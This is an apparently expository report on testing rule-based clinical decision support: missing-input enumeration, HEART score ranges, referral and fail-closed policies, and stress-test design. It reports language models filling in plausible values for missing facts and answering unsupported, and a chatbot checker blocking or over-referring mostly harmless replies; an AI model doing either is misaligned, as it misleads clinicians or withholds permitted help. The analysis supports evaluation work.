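If nothing is known about the subtype, every risk label breaks a rule for at least one possible subtype. EndoGov's rules require low risk at every stage for a POLE mutation, but high or high-intermediate risk for p53abn.

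The completions in C(X) should include unlikely values but not impossible combinations. Suppose an MMRd tumour is at stage IB and the entry for muscle invasion is empty. Stage IB implies deep invasion, so the label must be high-intermediate and the missing entry does not affect it. If the program also tries "no invasion", it will wrongly treat intermediate as a possible label.

### The range of a score

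For a points score, the program can often work out the lowest and highest possible totals. The HEART score estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 is moderate and 7 or more is high. If only troponin is missing, the result depends on the points from the other four items:

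| Points without troponin | Possible totals | Possible risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | Low |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | Low or moderate |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | Moderate |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | Moderate or high |

The missing test result could therefore change the risk group of a patient with 2 points, but not of one with 0 or 4. A doctor may still want the result for other reasons.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a score with one threshold T. If S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals possible given the known facts, those facts settle the decision when S_min ≥ T or S_max < T. When S_min < T ≤ S_max, the decision depends on the missing inputs. HEART has two thresholds, 4 and 7, so the program has to check both.

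When several inputs are missing, it helps to ask for them one at a time. Suppose a patient has 1 point and both the electrocardiogram and troponin are missing. The total could be from 1 to 5, and either result could affect the risk group. If troponin comes back normal, the range shrinks to 1 to 3, and the patient is at low risk whatever the electrocardiogram shows.

### Why three-valued logic is not enough

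SQL's three-valued logic can return "unknown" even when the missing value can't change the answer. For example, it returns "unknown" for "p or not p" when p is unknown. Enumerating both values of p shows that the statement is true either way.

Three-valued logic can return "unknown" even when the missing input could not change the verdict. This can happen when a guideline has separate branches with the same outcome, because the logic evaluates each branch separately and loses the information that they depend on the same fact. Suppose one rule assigns high risk to stage III tumours with abnormal p53, and another assigns high risk to stage III tumours with normal p53. If the p53 result is missing, a program that joins the two rules with "or" returns "unknown", although a stage III tumour is high risk either way.

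When three-valued logic returns true or false, enumeration gives the same answer, so its only error is to return "unknown" when the answer is already settled. A validator that uses three-valued logic may therefore request tests that cannot change the verdict, but this flaw will not make it accept a decision too early. Enumeration avoids the error, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly. Ten unknown yes/no facts have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have about a million. This growth is not a problem for EndoGov's form, where two missing entries with ten possible values each would give only 100 forms to check.

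### A comparison on 1,200 synthetic patients

In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) measured how much this method saves. The study used six clinical calculators, including the HEART score, a pneumonia score and a kidney function formula, with 200 invented emergency patients for each. Each fact had a 30% chance of being left out of the patient's note. Vera Zúñiga then selected cases so that half the notes did not settle the patient's category.

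Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, read each note and marked every fact as present, absent or unknown. It had to quote the words that supported each finding, and a program rejected any quotation that did not appear in the note. What happened next depended on the policy:

- *Ask for everything*: the program asks a clinician for every missing input.
- *Ask if it matters*: the program calculates the possible scores and asks only for inputs that could change the category.
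- *Missing means normal*: the program treats missing inputs as normal, as a standard benchmark for medical calculations does.
- *Agent*: a much stronger language model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the note itself and decides what to ask and when to answer.

A simulated clinician answered the questions from the patient's full record. Under-triage means putting a patient in a lower-risk category than the true one.

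| Policy | Correct category | Questions per case | Questions that could not matter | Answered too early | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for everything | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ask if it matters | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Missing means normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 8.5% |
| Agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Asking for a missing input only when it could change the verdict halved the number of questions without reducing accuracy. Treating missing inputs as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a category (95% confidence interval 7.1% to 10.2%).

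In a further simulation with perfect extraction, treating missing inputs as normal gave the right category in 96.4% of cases when 10% of the facts were missing, but in only 82.4% when half were missing. Asking for a missing input when it could change the verdict gave the right category in more than 99% of cases throughout.

The assumption that a missing value is normal is often right. In Vera Zúñiga's simulated population, only 10% of patients had a troponin level worth 2 points. For a patient with 2 points from the other HEART items, assuming a normal troponin would give the right risk group nine times out of ten. Enumeration identifies the remaining risk, but someone has to decide whether a one-in-ten chance of error is acceptable, and few doctors would accept it for a suspected heart attack.

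Asking works less well when the clinician cannot answer or answers wrongly. In a second test, the simulated clinician had no answer to 10% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 5%. The accuracy of the "ask if it matters" policy fell to 87.0%, slightly below the 88.0% for "missing means normal". Comparing overall accuracy alone would favor "missing means normal", the more dangerous policy, because this measure counts a refusal to choose a category as an error. When the policies that ask did choose a category, they were right about 97% of the time, compared with about 90% for "missing means normal", which still under-triaged 8.4% of patients.

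A system that asks for missing inputs also needs a rule for when it gets no answer. When a question went unanswered, Vera Zúñiga assigned the patient to the highest-risk category still possible. This kept under-triage at 0.3%, but it put roughly one patient in ten in too high a category when the clinician was unreliable.

The agent was more accurate than the program on untidy notes (99.8% against 98.6%), because the small model sometimes misread them. But with the unreliable clinician, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5%, and it answered too early in 2.7% of cases. The program never answered before its own record of the facts determined the category.

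Vera Zúñiga also applied the method to 584 published case reports of real patients. The documented facts settled the category in only 52%. The share was 90% for PERC, a checklist for ruling out a blood clot in the lung, probably because a single failed criterion settles the result. For HEART, it was 13%. Treating missing facts as normal gave the right category in 69% of all reports and 22% of the HEART reports. Hospital notes may be more or less complete than published reports, so a hospital would have to measure how often its own notes settle the category.

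### How well language models recognise a gap that matters

Some developers may prefer to let a language model judge whether it has enough information. Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on 94 cases built from 16 clinical scores. For each case, the model had to decide whether a patient met a criterion, and it could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". One score, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke adds 2 points and the threshold for high risk is 2, so a patient who has had a stroke is at high risk even if nothing else is known.

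Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on the scores it could explain correctly, to separate reasoning errors from gaps in knowledge. With a plain prompt, the models got 93% to 100% of cases right when all the facts were present, and 80% to 100% when facts were missing but the answer was still settled. When the missing facts left the answer open, the models identified it as open in only 11% to 64% of cases and otherwise gave an answer that the facts did not support.

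Watanabe and colleagues then told the models to reason step by step and to answer only if very confident. This raised the share of open cases they recognised to between 43% and 86%, but it also made some models refuse to answer settled cases. Llama 4 Maverick went from 64% to 86% on open cases and from 81% to 62% on settled ones. Across models and prompts, better results on one kind of case tended to come with worse results on the other (a rank correlation of −0.45). The prompts seem to have changed how often the models refused more than how well they distinguished the two kinds of case.

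The models made 125 errors with the step-by-step prompt. Their reasoning shows that in 102 of these, they filled in a plausible value for a missing fact and used it to reach a conclusion. In another 18, they treated the fact's absence as decisive, usually without checking whether the fact could affect the score.

The models in ClinDet-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Claude Opus 5.5 answered too early in only 0.2% of Vera Zúñiga's cases when the clinician was reliable. Unlike those models, however, it could ask questions and run the calculator.

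Diagnosis is harder than scoring because no formula defines when the evidence is sufficient. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients. At each of these 200 points, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra received the same evidence, but at least two chose different actions at 137 of the 200 points.

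The models had no information about how much evidence remained. Even with all the evidence, Qwen requested more in 50% of cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. A validator that tracks which entries are empty would not make this mistake.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 cases, they compared the fact it chose with one picked at random from those still hidden. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after receiving its chosen fact and 57.1% after a random one. It gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% and 38.1% of all cases, respectively. Both differences could be due to chance. Of the diagnoses it gave, 64.8% were right with its chosen fact and 66.7% with a random one, so choosing the question may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

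Giving Qwen the option to ask also reduced its correct diagnoses by 27, while wrong ones fell by only 2. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the option to ask, it lost 43 of those correct diagnoses, though it also turned 15 abstentions into correct ones. It avoided 14 of the wrong diagnoses, but new errors replaced most of them.

### What passing, blocking and referring cost

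Lyu and colleagues tested three policies by running their checker for mental-health chatbots on the same 500 prompts from a benchmark that tests for excessive caution. The prompts touch on sensitive health topics, but most of the safety models that screened them had judged them harmless.

The system's default policy is fail-closed, which means that when the language model cannot determine a fact, the system assumes the most cautious value. For example, it treats unknown distress as high distress. Lyu and colleagues also replayed the same facts under two other policies.

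| Policy for undetermined facts | Reply sent | Reply blocked | Conversation sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the most cautious value | 420, of which 364 with an added referral | 80 | 0 |
| Assume a value that triggers no check | 476, of which 5 with an added referral | 24 | 0 |
| Human review of any undetermined fact | 56 | 13 | 431 |

The fail-closed policy left only 56 replies unchanged. It added a line recommending professional help to 364 replies, 359 of them because the level of distress or impairment was undetermined. Human review would have required even more work, since 86% of the conversations would have gone to a person.

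These counts can also be expressed as certain and possible violations. In this system, each fact has one value that is the most cautious regardless of the other facts. Assuming that value therefore flags every certain or possible violation, while the fail-open policy flags only the certain ones. So 29 conversations had a certain violation (24 + 5), 415 had a possible but not certain one, and 56 had none. Human review of every undetermined fact would have covered those 415 and 16 more in which the missing fact could not have changed whether any check fired.

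EndoGov could not use the same fail-closed policy, because its rules guard against both too little and too much treatment. If it treated every missing p53 result as abnormal, it would recommend radiotherapy and chemotherapy for patients who need neither. A fail-closed version would have to withhold the label until someone supplied the result.

Much of the blocking in Lyu and colleagues' test may come from the wording of the extraction prompt, which did not specify whether a message with no sign of distress should count as "none" or "undetermined". An earlier version of the system blocked 6.0% of the same replies. After the team narrowed the definition of acute distress, among other changes, the language model left that fact undetermined in 56 conversations, and the fail-closed policy blocked all 56 replies. The overall block rate rose to 16.0%, though almost none of the increase came from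 changes to the rules. In another set of 294 conversations, switching to the fail-open policy changed only 2 outcomes, and human review would have diverted 42. The number of outcomes a policy changes on one set of inputs is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

Lyu and colleagues showed the measured downsides to the two clinicians on their team, who know these patients, and offered them three options. Both chose to keep maximum caution. The obvious argument for their choice is that a missed crisis could lead to a death, while an unnecessary referral takes the reader a few seconds.

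The case against the cautious default is also strong. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence that it catches any crisis that the alternatives would miss. On the conversations that clinicians had labelled, the system missed 2 of 13 replies that lacked a required crisis number, the same number as a language model acting as a judge. It blocked 22 of 50 replies to plainly harmless messages, while the judge blocked 4. People may also start to skip a referral that appears on nearly three-quarters of replies. The choice of default was not entirely neutral either, since maximum caution would have remained in force if the clinicians had not replied. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for users.

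*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) proves that its system fails closed: it either returns an answer that passed every programmed check or abstains. A system that always abstained would meet the same guarantee, so the proof does not settle what to do when an input is missing. The team has not yet measured how often its system abstains.

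### Referring the right patients

Referral is more efficient if errors are concentrated in a group that the system can identify. Dai and colleagues simulated a policy in which EndoGov releases a label only if the subtype comes from a direct test and refers every other patient to a clinician. The policy would have released labels for 66.9% of the 541 patients, and 98.6% of those labels would have been correct. About 179 patients would have gone to a clinician, including 26 of the 31 whom EndoGov had labelled wrongly, so clinicians would have reviewed about seven patients for each error referred to them.

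A simulation on the external dataset of 95 patients tested a stricter policy that releases only labels set by an override rule with full confidence. Under this policy, EndoGov would have released 17 labels, all correct, and referred the other 78 patients for review, including all 15 with wrong labels. That is about five reviews for each wrong label caught, but the system would decide only 17.9% of cases.

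Both simulations count a referral as a success, but a clinician who receives the same form and no new test may make the same mistake. A referral for a p53 stain would be more useful than one for a second opinion on the RNA result.

Wu and colleagues measured what happens when no clinician is available. Their checker asks the language model to repair an answer that breaks a rule, and stops the answer if the repair fails. With a clinician handoff, a message telling the user to consult a clinician replaces each stopped answer. Without a handoff, the original answer goes out. The results below are for 200 synthetic scenarios and the version of the checker that Wu and colleagues recommend:

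| Model | Violations without the checker | Violations with handoff | Violations without handoff | Answers withheld with handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

With a handoff, all five models look similarly safe, but a clinic using Qwen would have to handle nearly half of the cases itself, compared with one in 200 for a clinic using Gemma (last column). Without a handoff, half of Qwen's answers would break a rule.

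The violation rates with a handoff are low partly because of how Wu and colleagues count violations. A message that breaks no rule replaces each stopped answer, so a stopped answer cannot count as a violation. When Wu and colleagues removed important data from 2,935 scenarios, the violation rate with a handoff stayed at 0.0%, but a checker can achieve this by withholding answers. No clinician took over any case in the test.

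Much of the difference comes from how well each model can repair its answers. Qwen often failed to produce the structured record that the checker reads, and fewer than 10% of its repairs succeeded when the checker gave only basic instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 82% to 96% of its repairs. Developers who plan to refer difficult cases therefore need to know how many their model will produce and whether the clinic has enough staff to handle them.

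### Confident wrong values

Passing, blocking, asking and referring all start when the system detects that an input is missing, so none of them catches an input that is present but wrong. Enumerating the forms in C(X) does not help either, because they all keep the existing entries, including any wrong ones.

In EndoGov's external dataset, all 15 patients with a wrong label had NSMP on the form. C(X) therefore did not include the true subtype, and a rule that stopped forms with an empty subtype would have released all 15 labels. In Vera Zúñiga's real case reports, the true category lay outside the calculated range in 5% to 7% of cases, depending on the model that read the report. The calculation was correct, but the model had misread a fact, most often in the HEART reports. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar risk when signs of a crisis are spread over several messages. A system that sees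 only one of them may record "no crisis" with confidence, so a cautious default for undetermined facts will not apply.

The type of extraction error therefore matters as much as the number. In Vera Zúñiga's synthetic notes, the small model Qwen3.5-9B missed 17% of the findings that a note explicitly ruled out, but it marked them as unknown, so the program asked about them when they mattered and still reached 99.8% accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes recorded a fact as absent when the note did not mention it. This happened in about one in 45 cases and explains most of its small loss of accuracy.

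One possible defence is to question values that the extractor reports with low confidence. Vera Zúñiga's program asked the clinician to confirm a value if it could affect the category and its confidence was below 0.9. The program requested about 18 confirmations in 1,200 cases and caught 9 errors. Raising the threshold to 0.99 caught 19 errors but required nearly 1,000 confirmations. The extractor had reported most of the remaining wrong values with high confidence.

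Confidence was even less useful in EndoGov, where Dai and colleagues found that the probabilities were too high to indicate which patients to refer. The program also assigns a confidence of 1.0 to any label set by an override rule, however uncertain the evidence that triggered the rule. In the main dataset, RNA analysis wrongly identified 8 NSMP tumours as p53abn. The p53 rule would label each of these patients with a confidence of 1.0, so even the stricter referral policy from the external dataset would release them without referral.

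A source label can help the validator decide whether to consider values other than the one recorded. EndoGov, for example, records whether each subtype came from direct test results or from RNA. If the form lists "NSMP, inferred from RNA", the validator can treat the subtype as unconfirmed and include other subtypes in C(X). For a patient with an apparently low-risk tumour, it would then find a possible violation and could request a p53 stain. Two of the three oncologists who reviewed EndoGov's outputs independently said that the source label was useful. The reviewers' main concern was that the system should mark RNA-based cases more prominently for human review.

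Source labels can't show which individual values are wrong. Every RNA-based result gets the same source label, so the validator has to treat the correct ones as uncertain too. A patient's label can also be wrong when the source is trusted, because a laboratory can misread a p53 stain or the program can misapply a rule. The simulated policy that released only patients with direct test results still released five wrong labels.

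## How to design a stress test from constructed cases

A *constructed case* is a test input that someone writes or alters to provoke a particular failure, rather than one taken unchanged from practice. Constructed cases suit a rule-based validator because the combinations most likely to expose a fault are often rare. For example, a tester can write a case of a POLE-mutated serous tumour at stage IVB in a minute, though a hospital may not see one for years. But how to interpret the result depends on which cases the testers chose and what they counted as a success.

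### What EndoGov's test leaves open

Dai and colleagues describe their stress test in two sentences. They wrote 26 cases of four kinds, and the validator "intercepted" them all. They give no individual cases, so the examples in this table are only illustrations:

| Kind of case | Number | A case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that contradicts a rule | 8 | p53abn at stage II, proposed label low risk |
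| Missing or null field | 5 | No subtype on the form |
| Abnormal combination of inputs | 8 | Stage IA with deep muscle invasion |
| Stage at a boundary | 5 | MMRd at stage II, where R3_MMRd_ADV begins to apply |

The paper mentions no compliant controls, which are correct decisions that the validator should accept. Without them, a validator that flags every decision would get the same perfect score.

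It also does not define "intercepted". For a decision that contradicts a rule, the word most naturally means that the validator flagged the label and replaced it with the right one. For a null, it could mean several things. EndoGov checks the form for all six fields before it matches any rules, so that check may have rejected the form with an error. The validator may instead have flagged the gap, or filled in a default and corrected the label on that basis. Filling in a default could harm a patient, but it would still count as an interception.

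Many of the cases may not test soundness, although Dai and colleagues take the result as confirming it. A sound validator may accept a decision when a null value leaves no rule active, so blocking that decision demonstrates a fail-closed policy rather than soundness. Similarly, a form that lists both stage IA and deep invasion contradicts itself, but the proposed label may still comply with the rules. Only the 8 contradictory decisions and the 5 boundary cases, half of the total, clearly test soundness.

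The paper also does not report who decided the expected answers, or when. A developer who works them out from the 12 compiled rules will repeat any mistake in those rules, and one who looks at the output first may accept a wrong answer because it seems reasonable.

### Writing the expected answers first

Someone other than the programmer should use the guideline to write the expected answer to each case before anyone runs the test. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a system that recommends antibiotics before laboratory results arrive. Each case isolates one mechanism and specifies whether the system should recommend a particular class of antibiotic or abstain. Abstaining is the right answer when a required input is missing. The system must also give its reason for abstaining,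 which can be a missing input, a risk that the rules do not cover, conflicting signals, an explicit exclusion or remaining ambiguity.

Under this scheme, the correct answer to one of EndoGov's null cases might be "abstain, subtype missing", so a validator that filled in the subtype and issued a corrected label would fail the case.

The expected answer should name the rule that takes precedence and the label it requires. "Flag" alone is too vague, even for a complete form. Suppose a bug has disabled the p53 rule, and the test case is a serous p53abn tumour with a proposed label of low risk. The validator will still flag the case because the tissue-type rule also requires high risk, so a tester who expects only "flag" will not notice the bug.

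The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) contain an answer key with this kind of detail. Leapfrog is an American nonprofit that tests computerised physician order entry (CPOE), the software hospital doctors use to prescribe drugs. A prescriber enters orders for invented patients and records the warnings that appear. One order in the practice test is for 1,000 mg a day of the epilepsy drug phenytoin, which is an excessive dose. The software passes if it warns about the dose or blocks the order, but a warning about something else earns no credit. Another order combines two common constipation remedies, and the software should not warn about the combination.

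Each test case for EndoGov needs two expected answers, one from its compiled rules and one from the guideline, because the rules depart from the guideline in places. For example, the POLE rule omits the guideline's stage limit. A programmer should review any mismatch with the compiled rules, and a clinician any mismatch with the guideline. Cases on which two clinicians disagree are worth listing separately, since the guideline itself may be unclear.

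### Testing each rule from several sides

Every rule needs a case in which it fires and one in which it does not. It also needs cases for any stronger rule that can override it and any exception that can apply. The following forms would provide these cases for EndoGov's published p53 and tissue-type rules. The tumours are endometrioid and grade 1 unless otherwise stated in the table.

| Situation | Form | Required label |
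|---|---|---|
| General p53 rule fires | p53abn, stage IB, deep invasion | High |
| General p53 rule does not fire | NSMP, stage IB, deep invasion | Intermediate |
| p53 exception applies | p53abn, stage IA, no invasion | High-intermediate |
| p53 exception narrowly fails | p53abn, stage IA, superficial invasion | High |
| Tissue-type rule fires | NSMP, stage IB, serous, grade 3 | High |
| POLE rule overrides tissue-type rule | POLEmut, stage IB, serous, grade 3 | Low |

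A tester cannot use a form to check whether a POLE mutation takes precedence over abnormal p53, because the molecular agent decides that earlier. The tester has to give the agent both raw results and check that it reports POLEmut.

Under the published triggers, eight pairs of overriding rules can be active on the same form and require different labels. The POLE rule and the rule for MMRd tumours at stage II or above can each conflict with the tissue-type rule and the two rules for advanced stages. The p53 exception can conflict with the general p53 rule and the tissue-type rule. Each pair should have its own case. One such case is an MMRd tumour at stage III. Judging by EndoGov's published counts, the program appears not to follow its priorities for these tumours, and running this one case would show whether it does.

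A trigger with several conditions also needs a near miss for each condition. The p53 exception requires p53abn, stage IA and no muscle invasion, so it has three:

- NSMP, stage IA, no invasion
- p53abn, stage II, no invasion
- p53abn, stage IA, superficial invasion

High-intermediate is the wrong label for all of them. The two p53abn near misses, and versions with a null stage or invasion entry, would probably have reproduced the fault that gave two of EndoGov's patients this label.

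### Thresholds and matched pairs

Programmers often get a threshold wrong by one step, so a test should include values just on either side of it. If a hospital forbids metformin when eGFR is below 30, the validator should flag an order at 29 and accept one at 30. A validator mistakenly written to flag "30 or below" would pass tests at 20 and 60 but fail the one at 30. A test at 29.6 would also catch a validator that rounds before comparing and so wrongly accepts the order.

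Values far from any threshold need less attention. Vera Zúñiga's program divides each numeric input at the points where a clinical score changes and treats all values between two such points as the same.

EndoGov's published triggers distinguish stages IA, IB, II, III and IVB, with IVA just below the IVB boundary. Covering both sides of every boundary takes at least six forms, so the five boundary cases in Dai and colleagues' test cannot cover them all. Each form also needs one version with a correct label and one with a wrong label.

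This is the idea behind matched pairs. For every case that breaks a rule, the tester writes a compliant case that differs from it in one respect, either the proposed label or a single entry on the form:

| Form | Proposed label | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| p53abn, stage IB | Intermediate | Flag |
| p53abn, stage IB | High | Accept |
| NSMP, stage IB | Intermediate | Accept |

The validator passes a pair only if it flags the violation and accepts its partner. A validator that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero. When a pair fails, the single difference between the two cases helps locate the fault. For example, if the validator flags "intermediate" for both p53abn and NSMP, the programmer can start with the code that reads the subtype.

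Leapfrog's test uses controls for the same purpose, though not in pairs. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) explains that the test includes ordinary orders that should not prompt any alert. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on these orders, fewer than 1% of hospitals each year. The 2025 version also has a category for drug combinations with interactions too minor to justify interrupting a doctor, such as captopril with hydrochlorothiazide, two drugs for high blood pressure.

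### Deleting and replacing evidence

A tester can check how the validator handles missing evidence by starting from complete cases with known answers and deleting one field at a time. The table below shows this for five forms, each with a label that breaks EndoGov's published rules. The validator should flag a violation when it is certain from the remaining fields, and ask for the missing entry when a violation is only possible. None of the tumours has invaded the vessels, and all are endometrioid and grade 1 except the POLEmut one, which is serous and grade 3.

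| Deciding rule and complete form | Proposed (required) label | Subtype deleted | Stage deleted | Tissue type deleted | Grade deleted | Muscle invasion deleted | Vessel invasion deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1_POLE: POLEmut, IB, deep invasion | High (low) | Possible | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| R2_P53: p53abn, IB, deep invasion | High-intermediate (high) | Possible | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |
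| R2_P53_EX: p53abn, IA, no invasion | High (high-intermediate) | Certain | Possible | Certain | Certain | Possible | Certain |
| R3_MMRd_ADV: MMRd, II, superficial invasion | Intermediate (high-intermediate) | Possible | Possible | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| S1_NSMP_LO: NSMP, IA, superficial invasion | Intermediate (low) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Certain | Certain |

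In 20 of the 30 deletions, the remaining evidence is enough for the validator to flag the label. The subtype usually matters most, but not in the third row, where "high" is wrong for every subtype. A test that only checks whether the validator detects a null would miss these differences.

The test needs to delete fields in combination as well as singly, because one entry can make up for the loss of another. In the R2_P53 row, either stage IB or deep invasion rules out the p53 exception. If both are missing, the tumour could be at stage IA without invasion, and high-intermediate could be right. Six fields have only 63 combinations of deletions, so a program can try them all.

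The tester should then replace entries with the software's defaults and with plausible wrong values. Here are some replacements for the same p53abn patient, who is truly high risk and has a proposed label of high-intermediate:

| Change to the form | Validator's response under the published rules | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flags and corrects | High |
| Tissue type becomes serous | Flags and corrects | High |
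| Subtype becomes MMRd | Accepts | High-intermediate |
| Stage becomes IA and invasion becomes "none" | Accepts | High-intermediate |
| Subtype becomes NSMP | Flags and "corrects" | Intermediate |

In the last row, the validator intercepts a wrong label and replaces it with a worse one. A test that scored only interceptions would count this as a success, so the tester has to compare the final label with the correct one. The results also show which upstream mistakes do the most damage and where a second source of evidence would help.

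All of these changes are made to the form itself, so they show how the validator handles a null but not whether a null would ever reach it. To test that, the tester has to delete the evidence at its source. All 158 patients with p53abn tumours in EndoGov's main dataset had direct test results. A tester could remove the p53 result from each record, leave the other two tests in place, and see whether the form shows a null or "NSMP". Removing all three results would force the system to infer the subtype from RNA, and would show how often it misses p53abn tumours. Dai and colleagues mention a stress test on RNA alone but do not report this miss rate.

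Deleting a fact from free text takes more care, since another sentence may reveal it. Vera Zúñiga had Claude Sonnet 5 write notes for synthetic patients and told it to leave out each missing fact and any indirect clue to it. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared every note with the patient's true facts, and 22 of the 1,200 notes needed another attempt. Vera Zúñiga also planted traps in the cases, such as negations, unfamiliar units and readings from an earlier visit. These traps test whether the extractor produces a wrong value by itself, which is more realistic than typing one into the form.

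### When to test every form

Hand-picked cases can only cover problems that someone thought of. EndoGov's form is small enough for a program to test completely. One possible coding has four subtypes, six stages, five tissue types, three grades, three degrees of muscle invasion and three of vessel invasion. If every field can also be null, the number of possible forms is

5 × 7 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 13,440

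With four possible labels for each, there are 53,760 combinations to check.

Of these forms, 3,240 have no nulls. In 540 of them, the stage contradicts the muscle invasion (stage IA with deep invasion, or stage IB without it), and the validator should report these as inconsistent. Some of the other 2,700 are medically implausible, such as a grade 1 serous tumour, but the program still needs to handle them.

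EndoGov's published rules require exactly one label for 2,652 of the 2,700 forms. These forms give 2,652 compliant decisions and 7,956 violations, so the exhaustive test has its own controls. The remaining 48 forms match only S5_DEFAULT, the rule that prescribes no label. All 48 describe NSMP tumours of grade 1 or 2, and 36 of them are at stage II. Low-grade stage II tumours are not bizarre, so a tester looking for strange cases could easily overlook this gap.

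53,760 answers are too many to write by hand, so a second, independently written program has to generate them. Clinicians can examine any disagreements between this program and the validator, and the hand-written cases can test both programs. For the 10,200 forms with at least one null, the second program can classify each label as a certain, possible or excluded violation.

Exhaustive testing becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Forty yes/no facts have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take almost 13 days to test at a million checks per second. A tester can often shrink the problem by grouping values that the rules treat alike, or by enumerating only the fields that affect a given rule. A solver like the one Lyu and colleagues used can sometimes check the remaining combinations. It is impossible to list every free-text input, so tests of the extractor have to use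 samples.

Sampling real patients also lets us estimate what share of them have a form without a required label, which enumeration cannot do. The 48 such forms are 1.8% of the 2,700, but the share of patients who have one could be much larger or smaller.

### Seeded faults

A *seeded fault* is an error that testers introduce on purpose to see whether a check finds it. Das and colleagues' system for dengue, malaria and influenza records its reasoning, and they seeded faults in those records. They made five faulty copies of each of 90 records and ran a validator on all 450 copies.

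| Seeded fault | What the validator has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| No facts listed in support of a step | Notice that the list is empty |
| A false fact about the patient | Compare the fact with the patient's data |
| An unknown rule | Look up the rule |
| A source file that does not exist | Look for the file |
| A recommended test outside the approved catalogue | Look up the test |

The validator caught all 450 faulty copies and accepted all 90 unaltered records. Accepting the unaltered records shows that it does not simply reject everything, which makes this result more informative than EndoGov's. But the 450 faults are only five kinds of error, each repeated 90 times, and a simple look-up can find most of them. Harder faults would put a valid value in the wrong place, such as a real rule that does not apply to the patient, or combine two errors that are consistent with each other.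 Das and colleagues limit their claim to the single faults they specified. Their validator also compares each record with the system's own output, so it cannot determine whether a recommendation is right for the patient.

Faults seeded in the rules serve a different purpose, which is to test the test cases. The tester copies the program, changes one rule and runs every case again. If they all still pass, the set is too weak to detect that fault. With EndoGov's published rules, quite small details decide whether a case works:

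| Seeded fault | Case that exposes it | Similar case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| POLE rule drops to priority 5 | POLEmut, stage IB, serous | POLEmut, stage IB, endometrioid |
| R3_MMRd_ADV starts at stage III instead of II | MMRd, stage II, superficial invasion, vessels clear | The same tumour with vessel invasion |
| Link between the p53 rules is missing | p53abn, stage IA, no invasion | p53abn, stage IA, superficial invasion |
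| Null muscle invasion counts as "none" | p53abn, stage IA, invasion null | p53abn, stage IB, invasion null |
| Rule for stage IVB is missing | None | Any stage IVB tumour |

In the second row, vessel invasion hides the fault because another rule, S4_MMRd_HI, then requires the same label. In the last row, no case can expose the fault through the label, because the rule for stage III and above already covers every stage IVB tumour. A tester would have to check which rule appears in the log. Finding such a rule is useful because a rule that never affects the label may not be doing what its author intended.

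Where the tester puts the fault also matters, because only the independently written answers will reveal a fault in the code that EndoGov's validator probably shares with the program that assigns labels.

### Changes that should make no difference

An *invariance test* changes something that should not affect the answer and checks whether the answer stays the same. Dai and colleagues added contradictory high-risk findings about the tissue to all 48 POLE-mutated cases in their main dataset, and no prediction changed.

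This result is expected from the design, because the POLE rule uses only the subtype and takes precedence over every other rule. The test therefore confirms that the code follows the design. Dai and colleagues altered the structured inputs but not the slides, so the test does not show whether a misleading slide could cause an extraction error.

A program that ignored tissue type would also pass this test, so the tester needs a second test in which the same change should alter the result. If the tester enters "serous" for low-risk NSMP tumours, all of them should become high risk. Removing the POLE mutation from the 48 altered cases should also change their labels.

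The test designer also has to take the expected invariance from the guideline. If a tester changed the stage of all 48 cases to IVB, the published POLE rule would still classify them as low risk, and a tester who trusted that rule would record 48 successes. Under the guideline, these patients belong in a different group, so the correct result is 48 failures.

Changes to the order of the fields, capitalization, or equivalent wording, such as "abnormal p53" for "p53abn", should also never matter. Vera Zúñiga used property-based testing, which generates many inputs and checks a general statement on each. The statements included that filling in missing values never produces a score outside the calculated range, and that an input marked irrelevant by the program being tested never changes the risk category. A similar test for a validator would check that once it has marked a violation as certain,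 no value for the missing entries makes the label acceptable.

### Testing the system that the hospital uses

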